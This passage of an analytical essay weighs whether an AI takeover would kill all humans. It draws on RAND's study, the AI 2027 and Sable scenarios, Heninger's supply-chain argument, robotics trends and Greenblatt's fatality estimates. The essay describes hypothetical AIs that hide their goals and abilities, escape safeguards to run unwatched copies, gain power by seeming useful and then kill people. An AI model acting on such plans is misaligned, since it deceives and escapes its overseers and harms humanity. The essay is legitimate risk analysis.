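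RAND's third scenario is far more dangerous after a takeover than before one. Making the gases requires an enormous industry, and an AI in control would have one. It would no longer need to hide its purpose from inspectors, and it could prevent anyone from cooling the planet. Islands, which are the main obstacle in the other scenarios, would offer no protection. If the team's calculation is roughly right, an AI with secure control of the world's industry, and no need for people to run it, could almost certainly kill everyone. Neither the study nor the reply makes this argument in full, but together they make a good case for premise 3 on that condition.

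### What the reply assumes

The Observatory assumes that an AI could gain control. The Dutch example shows that a strong attacker can win without killing many people, but it is little help in explaining how a computer program would become that attacker. The reply suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media, or steal money to hire them. These are reasonable possibilities, but the Observatory itself calls them speculative and accepts that calculations would do little to settle the matter.

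The example also depends on what people expect after they surrender. Most of the Dutch expected to go on living under occupation, and the Germans had uses for Dutch farms and factories. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to stop fighting. The AI would have to hide its aim, or acquire it later, so deception, the third capability on RAND's list, remains necessary until the AI is secure. Surrender is also not always complete. The Dutch government escaped to London and continued the war from there.

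In the Observatory's version, extinction follows a takeover only "if desired". That condition is premise 4, which the reply leaves as open as RAND does. The Observatory praises the study's focus on capabilities and says that once an AI is capable of taking control, it is dangerous, whether because of its own goals or because people might misuse it. That's true, but how dangerous it is still depends on what the AI or those people would want. For example, governments have had the means to kill hundreds of millions of people for over 60 years and have not done so.

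One reader of the reply complained that it changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only ways of causing extinction. The complaint is fair to RAND, which asked whether certain methods could kill everyone while governments, armies and laboratories were still free to resist. The answer is useful even if an AI would prefer to take power first. But Vermeer's article is about whether AI could kill off humans, and a takeover followed by extinction would count as doing so.

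RAND researchers take loss of control seriously in other work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a distinct kind of emergency. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world.

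### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. They were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

A list of methods that people have thought of can show that extinction is possible if one of them works, but it can't rule extinction out, because a method that works may be missing from the list. An engineer in 1930 who calculated the most damage a single aeroplane could do to a city would have been wrong by a factor of thousands within 15 years, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission. Biologists were also slow to see the danger of mirror bacteria. A superintelligence would presumably find possibilities that people have missed, and probably find them faster.

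Several readers were unimpressed by this objection. One wrote that a rogue AI would still have limited tools, and asked why the reply gave no example of a strategy that would work. The request is reasonable, because intelligence does not remove physical limits. If the calculations in LA-602 are correct, no superintelligence could set fire to the atmosphere with an atomic bomb. If "it would think of something" counted as an answer to every obstacle, no evidence could count against premise 3.

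The possibility of unknown methods should make people less confident that an AI would fail, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to succeed. It mainly weakens Vermeer's general conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, since the team examined only three methods. It has much less effect on particular findings, such as that today's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. People might also discover new methods, with or without AI, so the same possibility weakens the claim that human-caused disasters leave survivors.

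Vermeer opposes halting AI development, arguing that people value its likely benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This judgement about costs and benefits doesn't follow from the three scenarios. The article recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would make extinction less likely whether the threat came from people or from an AI that had not yet won, but they only work while governments can enforce them.

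## Two takeover scenarios, and the workers an AI would need

The Existential Risk Observatory complained that RAND had left out the obvious plan for an AI, which is to take control first and kill people later. Two long stories from 2025 follow that plan, and nobody survives in either. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, released the first, AI 2027, in April. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, tell the second in three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September.

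In both scenarios, the AI spends most of its time getting people to build the machines that will replace them. That construction matters more to premise 3 than the weapons do.

### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings, which split in autumn 2027. By then a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person and cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences. A committee of company and government officials hears evidence that something is wrong. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

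Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice, manages the economy well and enters the armed forces after warning that China is building terrible weapons, while the Chinese AI gives Beijing the same warning about America. AI 2027 deliberately avoids any superhuman mind control and says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control of their future.

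The AI waits another two and a half years before turning on people, and it uses the time to build factories. The United States and China set up special economic zones where displaced workers build robot plants under the AI's detailed instructions, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to merge into a common successor, and people mistake the merger for a peace settlement. The successor has no rival left, but it still delays because that makes its takeover more certain to succeed.

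In mid-2030, people finally get in the way of its expansion. Engineered diseases kill most of them within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and on submarines. The AI stores scans of its victims' brains "for future study or revival", so the extinction might in principle be reversible, though nothing in the story suggests that anyone would be revived.

The scenario covers the killing of the last survivors in half a sentence. That seems fair, since an AI with tens of millions of robots and no opponents could probably search every bunker. The scenario's plausibility depends mainly on the earlier steps. People have to hand over their armies and industries despite clear warnings, the AI has to keep goals that leave people out, and the robots have to multiply very fast.

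The authors assume that the robot economy could double in about a year, even without trading with people. They note that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, whereas the human economy takes about twenty years to double. If output started at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, the AI would have about 32 million new robots by mid-2030.

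The team behind the story has kept checking it against events. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace. The team's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the story by mid-2026. At 75% of the original pace, the killing would move from mid-2030 to about the spring of 2032, if every event slipped in proportion.

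That calculation is only mechanical, because the update covers software milestones such as automated coding, not the robots or the ending. An earlier revision, which moved superintelligence to around 2034, also did not include a prediction about whether AI would destroy humanity, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of".

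### Sable

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, outlines their story about an AI called Sable. Sable gets past its safeguards, runs a copy of itself that nobody is watching, starts a pandemic and improves itself until it is superintelligent. It then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

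The pandemic kills about a tenth of humanity in six months, while android factories make up for the lost workers, according to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book. Sable does not intend it to kill everyone. During the crisis, people come to rely on AI and build more computing power for it even as the population falls, as I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* explains. Sable therefore uses the disease mostly to make people build what it needs.

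Sable keeps building fusion plants, without hunting down the last survivors, until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories. The oceans eventually boil away as coolant. AISafety.info relies on this side effect, and a rough calculation shows how it could work. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, while the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Ten doublings of today's power use would add about 20,000 terawatts of heat and might warm the planet by about 30 °C, leaving little except the polar regions habitable. One or two more doublings would probably make those uninhabitable too.

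That would take well over two centuries at the human economy's pace, but about twelve years at AI 2027's pace of one doubling a year. (Solar panels would add much less heat than fusion plants, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway.) So the ending is physically reasonable, provided Sable's industry doubles every year and nobody can switch it off.

Kraus doubts the earlier steps. Better security at AI companies and laboratories could stop Sable early, and inventing self-copying microscopic factories might be very hard, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. Kraus also finds it implausible that, in the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years.

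The people in the story are unaware partly because Sable hides what it can do. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but avoids doing so because a proof would attract attention. Real governments have had more warning and are more aware than the people in the book, though they may still respond badly. In September 2026, for example, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management.

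In *Resources for Part II*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a handful of plausible choices is enough to make any particular path unlikely. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version and consider a much faster one plausible. The ending is their best guess at what physics allows, although they concede in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that the particular technologies are speculative.

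Their main defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. In chess, a spectator who can't predict the moves can still be confident that a strong program will beat an amateur. But the spectator knows the rules and has seen such programs win thousands of times, whereas nobody has seen an AI try to take over a world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to the book, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables where readers would expect evidence. That's a reasonable complaint about the book's confidence. A story can still show which steps an argument needs, and one important step appears in both of these. The AI waits until it can run an industry without people.

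### Hunting the last survivors

An AI like those in the stories would continue after the first blow, notice who was left, change its approach and build whatever new tools it needed. Together, these four abilities distinguish it from a bomb or a virus, but not from human institutions, which have them too.

The campaign against smallpox used all of them. From 1967, health workers searched for cases across dozens of countries, changed strategy when mass vaccination was not enough, and adopted a better needle. They found the last natural case in Somalia in October 1977. Conservationists similarly set out to remove every rat from South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic where rats had lived for some two centuries, and searches in 2018 found none left.

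Other campaigns have gone worse. A commenter on The Argument, an online magazine, pointed out that people would gladly be rid of the mosquito that carries malaria but are nowhere close to eliminating it. Persistence and intelligence evidently don't guarantee success. People would be harder to find than mosquitoes in some ways, because they would know that something was hunting them. But they are far fewer, breed slowly, and need shelter, food and often heat, all of which leave traces.

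States have also used these abilities against people, and some of the victims survived. In several cases, someone stopped the killers. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army, ended the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi after about a hundred days, and a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. Other victims escaped, including many Armenians who survived the Ottoman deportations of 1915 by crossing a border. Sometimes the killers found a use for their victims. German troops in what is now Namibia killed most of the Herero people from 1904, but Berlin then withdrew the extermination order and the colony put survivors to forced labour. In many genocides, people on the perpetrators' side also hid victims or let them go.

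An AI that controlled the whole world would face no rebel army, and nobody could escape across a border. It is less clear whether anything on its own side would disobey. Copies of one system would presumably share its goals, but Kraus thinks billions of capable AI agents might exist by then and some could resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if nobody knows how to steer such agents, they may well collude with each other and leave people out. Some Herero had protection because they were useful to their killers, and people would have the same protection from an AI for as long as it needed human workers.

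Whatever their abilities, human killers also differ from an AI because their own survival means that some people are still alive. A state that hunted down everybody outside its borders would leave its own population, and Aum Shinrikyo meant to leave its own members. Human pursuers can cause extinction only if they are willing to die too or lose control of what they have started.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack our civilisation over the internet. These attackers would need no ability that armies lack. They would be so dangerous partly because they could ruin the Earth without harming themselves. This is probably the best reason to think that an AI deliberately pursuing survivors would differ in kind from a state doing so.

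The difference would shrink if people built machines to pursue survivors. A regime facing defeat could set drones to hunt on their own, much like the unstoppable bomb Kahn imagined. The drones might outlast the regime, but like an AI, they would soon need spare parts and electricity.

### Heninger's argument

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that this would probably be suicide for the AI.

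Data centres run on electricity from power stations that people operate, and the grid has many parts that break. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the knowledge involved is unwritten and passes from engineer to engineer, and rival organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed the people who do this work would lose the electricity and replacement processors it needs to keep running.

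Heninger accepts that a very intelligent AI might work out how to do the jobs itself, but argues that it could not be confident of this without trying. Capable robot hands would not be enough, because most people have capable hands and still need years to learn a skilled trade. An AI that killed everyone before testing its whole supply chain would be relying on skills it had never used. People would also find it much easier to see whether an AI was running such tests, for example by making chips, than whether it was lying about its goals.

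Heninger also considers an AI that does not mind dying. The usual argument that AIs would seek power assumes they have long-term goals, which they must survive to pursue. An AI without such goals would not need to survive, but it would also have less reason to kill everyone. Heninger acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the same.

This is a good argument against the sudden version of the story, but not against AI 2027 or the Sable story, where the AI lets people live until it no longer needs them. It also concerns the AI's survival rather than humanity's. An AI that misjudged its own skills could kill everyone, for example by releasing the greenhouse gases that RAND studied, and then break down itself.

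However, an AI would be worse than a nuclear war only if it kept working after its first attack. If it stopped a few weeks later, people on remote islands would have roughly the same chances as after any other disaster. Armstrong's claim that the last 5% would die "soon after" therefore depends on the AI being able to maintain itself, which is also the fourth capability on RAND's list.

### Robots, delay and human helpers

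The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Heninger that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more. He thought Heninger had not tried hard enough to see the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious ways to reduce it.

Heninger's conclusion is more convincing for electricity than for chips. An AI alone in the world would have no customers, so it might run on a hundredth of today's chips and keep the rest as spares. If chips wear out mostly through use, the supply could then last far longer than seven years. Electricity would be a much tighter limit, because most power stations need regular fuel and repairs, and without operators large parts of the grid would probably fail within days.

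Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, largely agrees with Heninger about what the AI needs. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin argues that without robots an AI could rule over people, or kill everyone and itself, but could not kill everyone and survive. Microscopic machines would be the fastest route, but ordinary robots would also work. An AI that secretly ran one country might build the core of a robot industry in about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

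Turchin sees several problems with this slower plan. The industry would have to grow until it was about as large as the world economy, which is hard to hide, and other countries might attack before it was ready. The delay would also give other AIs time to take over other countries. In AI 2027, the robot factories don't need to be hidden, because governments want them for the arms race, investors grow rich from them, and workers move to the zones for high pay. If that happened, the visibility that Heninger counts on would not help much, because people would see the factories and approve.

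An AI could also keep some people working for it. Heninger doubts this because the AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which measures AI abilities, takes the possibility more seriously. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she writes that misaligned AIs could persuade or coerce people into building what the AIs lack, and might even control the world while depending on human labor.

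The workers an AI would need most may not need special skills. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that in the first stage of an AI-driven industrial boom, AIs will direct ordinary human workers, and that fully automatic factories will come second. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed that an AI could one day run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything. Lee hoped that people would not put up with it. As long as such a society lasted, its people would be disempowered, but the AI would have a strong reason to keep its workers alive.

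### Robots and factories in late 2026

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee was far more sceptical in their debate later that year, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, giving a chance below 10% within 20 years, a median estimate of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

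No AI is close to doing without human workers yet. Cotra observes in a later post in Planned Obsolescence that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming enormously more productive, but they would sit idle without people to operate them. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point when machines can first produce anything at all by themselves, and thinks AI is much nearer to it in AI research than in making chips and electricity.

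AI research itself seems to be changing quickly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. Kokotajlo's figure for August was a factor of two, and a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Kokotajlo expects the part of the speed-up above normal human pace to double every five months. At that rate the factor would rise from two to about 20 in roughly 21 months, by the spring of 2028, and he estimates that a company would then rather lose its programmers than its AI. Cotra would not be greatly surprised if AIs could already make slow progress in AI research with no people involved.

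Physical work still depends on people. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, but most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a few movements. For over two decades, the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run a plant where robots build other robots for weeks at a time with nobody present. People still bring in materials and make repairs, and the plant relies on suppliers that employ many people.

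Robots that could take over the remaining jobs are rare. Cotra says manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but that they are not very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is their "brains", which are improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which have nothing like a person's sense of touch. Lee worries even more about upkeep, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow cannot replace a worker who lasts for decades. Lee once expected sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere soon, since they already worked well. Six years later, their manufacturer had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not common.

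Counting humanoids could be misleading, though. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls it "cartoonish" to imagine such robots simply replacing people in factories, and predicts that AI will transform production in other ways. Lee also thinks specialised machines will do most of the work, but concludes that production could grow enormously and still depend on people, because a firm that can automate 99% of a job will often just hire somebody for the last 1%.

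Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. AI 2027 has about that many robots by the time of the killing, so the story is at least consistent on this point, although its much larger AI population would presumably need more workers. The speed of the robot build-up is doubtful. Going from 10,000 humanoid robots a year to the story's million a month takes about ten doublings. Allowing for the delay its authors now estimate, the world would have a little over three years from late 2026 to achieve this. By comparison, American aircraft production doubled about four times in four years during the Second World War, between 1940 and 1944.

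Raw materials would not be the obstacle, since twelve million robots of 70 kg each would weigh less than 1% as much as the cars the world builds in a year. A superintelligence might also organise the switch far better than any wartime planner. If production instead doubled every year from 10,000, the total would reach 30 million in a little under twelve years, or around 2038. That is fairly close to Cotra's forecast, but it assumes that the robots work well and last, which Lee doubts.

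Cotra thinks very intelligent AIs might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology, and she doesn't think the chance of this is very low. Lee thinks smart enough AIs would probably find something like this eventually, but that it might take decades. The Sable story depends on this faster route, whereas AI 2027 reaches extinction with ordinary factories.

An AI would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everybody who worked in the world's chip factories vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could easily need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AIs to learn much of this knowledge before any takeover, because chip production can't keep up with demand and automating it would be very profitable. If so, companies would remove this protection for commercial reasons, without any AI having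 to plot it.

Cotra would like someone to map the supply chain from mines to data centres and track how many people it still needs. Lee doubts that the number could fall to a few thousand before robots can do everything, because the remaining jobs are scattered and some must be done on site, such as at a mine in Chile. But if the number did fall that far, an AI could keep itself running with a small group of coerced or willing helpers while everyone else died. The group would be about the size of a minimum viable population, and its members would be safe only until the AI could replace them.

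## An AI in full control that lets people live

Suppose an AI has already replaced its last human worker. It runs the world's factories, power stations and armies, nobody can resist it, and most of humanity is still alive because the takeover didn't require killing them. Premise 4 implies that the AI would kill these people anyway, either deliberately or as a side effect of something else it did.

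*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an enormously powerful AI whose goals ignore people won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. It considers an AI that people can still punish, one that competes with rivals for what people produce, one that has no rivals, and one that has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI with a fully automated economy is closest to the last case, which the paper considers the bleakest.

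### Death as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects that an AI completely indifferent to people would collect the Sun's energy, and the Earth would freeze without sunlight. It would burn plants and animals as fuel, because they contain more energy than it takes to harvest them. It would also get rid of people so that they could not build a rival superintelligence. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that such an AI might take planets apart for raw materials, or cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero to make its computers more efficient.

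Some of these reasons are much weaker than others. Burning every living thing on Earth would release about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days, and the Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Preventing a rival AI wouldn't require killing anyone. Carl Shulman replied to Soares that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

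Heat and lost sunlight are more serious. As in the Sable story, an industry that stayed on Earth could make the planet uninhabitable after about a dozen doublings of today's power use. Using the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings, and most of that industry would have to be in space. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated in 2013 that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Most of the material would move in the last four years, so people on Earth might notice little change in the sunlight until near the end.

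*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the argument formally. In the model, an AI whose only goal is making paperclips diverts all energy and materials to them, and humanity's chance of survival is zero from the start. But this result follows directly from the assumption that the AI leaves people nothing to live on, so the model cannot show whether a real AI would leave them something.

One reply is that an AI might be content with a small amount of energy. Yudkowsky answers in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another, because companies want AIs that keep trying. In a 2024 test, for example, OpenAI's model o1 was assigned to break into software that had failed to start, and o1 found a way to start it. This supports the claim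 that developers reward persistence, but persisting at an assigned task is very different from seeking all of the Sun's energy.

Another reply is that an AI might keep people alive because it could gain from trading with them. Economists have known since the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that the stronger side may still gain more by taking the weaker side's land. Similarly, once there were cars, many horses were no longer profitable to feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

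Horses did not die out, however. Soares explains that some people like horses and so kept them after they stopped being useful. The side-effect argument is therefore sound for an AI that does not care about people at all, but it does not establish how much an AI would have to care about people to spare them.

### The price of sparing people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI in full control could keep people alive without slowing its expansion much. It could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then continue. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

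An AI that delays loses resources mainly because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually control. A comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online survey from December 2025, puts the loss from a one-month delay at about one part in a trillion.

The AI would also lose little by leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth. Yudkowsky puts the loss at about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77, and argues that Arnault won't send a stranger that sum merely because he is rich. He and Greenblatt therefore roughly agree about how little the AI would give up, but disagree about whether it would want to give up even that much.

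A tiny share can still be a large amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. A trillionth of them is 0.4% of one galaxy, or about 400 million stars in a galaxy like ours. An AI that mildly preferred humanity's survival, but valued even one extra star more, would not wait a month for us. Greenblatt means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small share of its resources however large the total. Many people care about others in this way, and few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an empty one. It is unclear how common such preferences would be among AIs.

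Survival on these terms might not be pleasant. An AI with only a very small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans after moving people into shelters not much better than the concrete bunkers in Armstrong's interview. It might also scan people's brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks this could take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources, and counts it as death unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

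### Where a motive might come from

Developers train AIs on enormous amounts of human writing and reward them for treating people well, so an AI might still have some concern for people even if its main goals had gone wrong. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to how people would probably feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want it to die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources.

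The AI might also spare people because it expects others to reward it. It could expect to meet aliens one day who would trade for living humans, or who would distrust an AI that had exterminated its makers. Some researchers suggest that an AI might even cooperate with distant civilisations it could never contact, assuming that they reason as it does and will cooperate in return within their own territory. The AI might also spare people because it could not rule out being in a simulation run to test how it treated them.

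Greenblatt has told a reader that perhaps 60% of his confidence that an AI would have a slight motive to let people live comes from trade, and 40% from the AI's own preferences. He thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about such things, but says it isn't obvious that the AI would respond to them. Soares has called one version of the argument about distant cooperation "mumbojumbo". Nobody has evidence about what aliens would pay for, so it is hard to justify much confidence either way.

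A slight motive could also be too weak. Greenblatt gives three ways this could happen:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it far more than a millionth of what it values.
- Several AIs are racing each other to expand, and any that stops to protect people loses a substantial share to the others.
- The AI makes mistakes, or never gets round to something so unimportant to it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A lead of a few days would make almost no difference to AIs as a group, but it might decide a war between two of them. Soares expects no long fight over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, conflict between AIs is less of a danger to people, but human survival then depends on the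 preferences of one system.

Competition could also reduce AIs' concern for people over time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AIs that sometimes fail and that people may choose to restart. Treating people well helps the AIs as long as people mainly restart the ones that do. This advantage weakens as AIs become more able to restart themselves, and a sufficiently independent AI population can keep growing while humanity shrinks. Even if some good treatment persists, the amount that best helps AIs multiply may be less than people need.

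### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to let people live at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would be too weak at 20%. That makes people safe from industrial growth in 85% × 80% = 68% of cases. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, on which the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources, and which would overcome most of the obstacles. Including this possibility lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the share of cases where people are safe to about 72%. Because some AIs may not want to expand quickly, he ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

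The notes include no derivation of the 15%, but it equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people. That makes sense, because Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with full power and no such motive would kill everybody.

He then adds two smaller risks. An AI might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounted to killing them, perhaps because its training had focused so heavily on humans. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction. He adds another 5% for the chance that the takeover itself kills everyone, since an AI that was not yet secure could find people easier to kill than to control. The total is 24%, which he rounds to 25%.

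If everyone dies in 25% of takeovers, those cases add 25 percentage points to the average death toll. In the other 75%, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 points. On average, a takeover would therefore kill about half of humanity, or a little over 4 billion people.

A reader who agreed with much of the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%. This reader thought there would probably be no takeover if developers knew how to make an AI care about people in the right way. The table shows how the estimate changes if everyone dies whenever the AI has no motive to spare them and the other risks stay the same in the remaining cases.

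| Chance of at least a slight motive | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 24% | 51% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 12.5% (the reader) | 89% | 93% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the first column, which nobody knows how to measure. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave about a one in three chance that a takeover would kill everyone. He later decided that was too high, and put the chance of more than 99% of people dying at perhaps 20%. He describes the 2025 notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

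His 25% also differs somewhat from the usual meaning of a probability of human extinction. It covers only the first 300 years after a takeover. People whom the AI changed beyond recognition without their consent would count as dead even if their bodies were alive, but humanity would not count as extinct if everyone had chosen to become software.

Even so, the estimate is very different from Armstrong's claim that the last survivors would die soon after the rest. It is also 2,500 to 25,000 times higher than Oman's figures for a severe nuclear winter. But a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, compared with 76 to 85% in the pessimistic famine model. If both estimates were right, a takeover would be much more likely than the worst nuclear war to kill everyone, but would kill fewer people on average.

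### The argument over slight kindness

Christiano bases his case for slight kindness on people, who care a little about what weaker creatures want even when those creatures can do nothing for them. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this kindness. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on almost any cause, including gods they doubt exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would have less than a millionth as much kindness.

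Christiano also argues that kindness on this scale doesn't need a special explanation. Human preferences are a messy mixture, with room for a few kind ones. AI training is messy too, and it rewards systems for being kind or at least appearing so. He thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but considers claims of near-certain death unjustified.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could care about people in many ways, few of which would turn out well. Conservationists would probably change nature if they could, for instance by removing the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise change them first. It might also grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the moral values of the 2020s forever.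 They add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time today is not necessarily 95% nice.

In his exchange with Soares, Christiano answered that ordinary people who try to help someone will stop if that person objects, and that a helper can tell people don't want to die without having a complete theory of what they want. Soares was not convinced, because creatures can agree to each step of a change and still end up with a result they would have hated. But he changed his view slightly, and came to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random goals would alter existing people instead of killing them.

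Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be terrible but would not be extinction. People stuck with the morals of the 2020s would still be alive, and so would people whose development the AI secretly steered. Their argument is therefore a more convincing reason to expect a bad future than to expect that no one survives, which is what premise 4 requires.

Human history gives some support to both sides. In 1987, when only 27 California condors were left, biologists caught the last wild ones and bred them in zoos. There are now more than 500. The rescue resembles Greenblatt's shelters in that the condors survived because people cared about them, but on terms the birds did not choose. But people have also wiped out many species that would have been cheap to save, often without noticing until it was too late.

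Christiano found one argument against his view compelling, which is that training may eventually remove an AI's kindness if kindness lowers its score. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to see when it put them at a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. He doubts that training would usually remove kindness, because treating people well normally earns a high score. Researchers can at least study this in existing systems, unlike the preferences of aliens.

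For now, 85% seems too high and 10% too low. An AI that learned most of what it knows from people might care about them, but nobody has shown that it would still care once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

### Survival without power

Greenblatt estimates that at least some people would survive three out of four AI takeovers, but they would be permanently disempowered. They might still live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. If it gave them any resources at all, it could use those resources extremely well on their behalf.

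People would lose nearly everything else that humanity might have become. They might have a single planet or less instead of billions of galaxies, with no prospect of more. Yudkowsky and Soares call that outcome a cosmic-scale tragedy even if the people are happy. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) identifies humanity's loss of control over its own future as the ethical catastrophe. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a paper by Morgan Luck arguing that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

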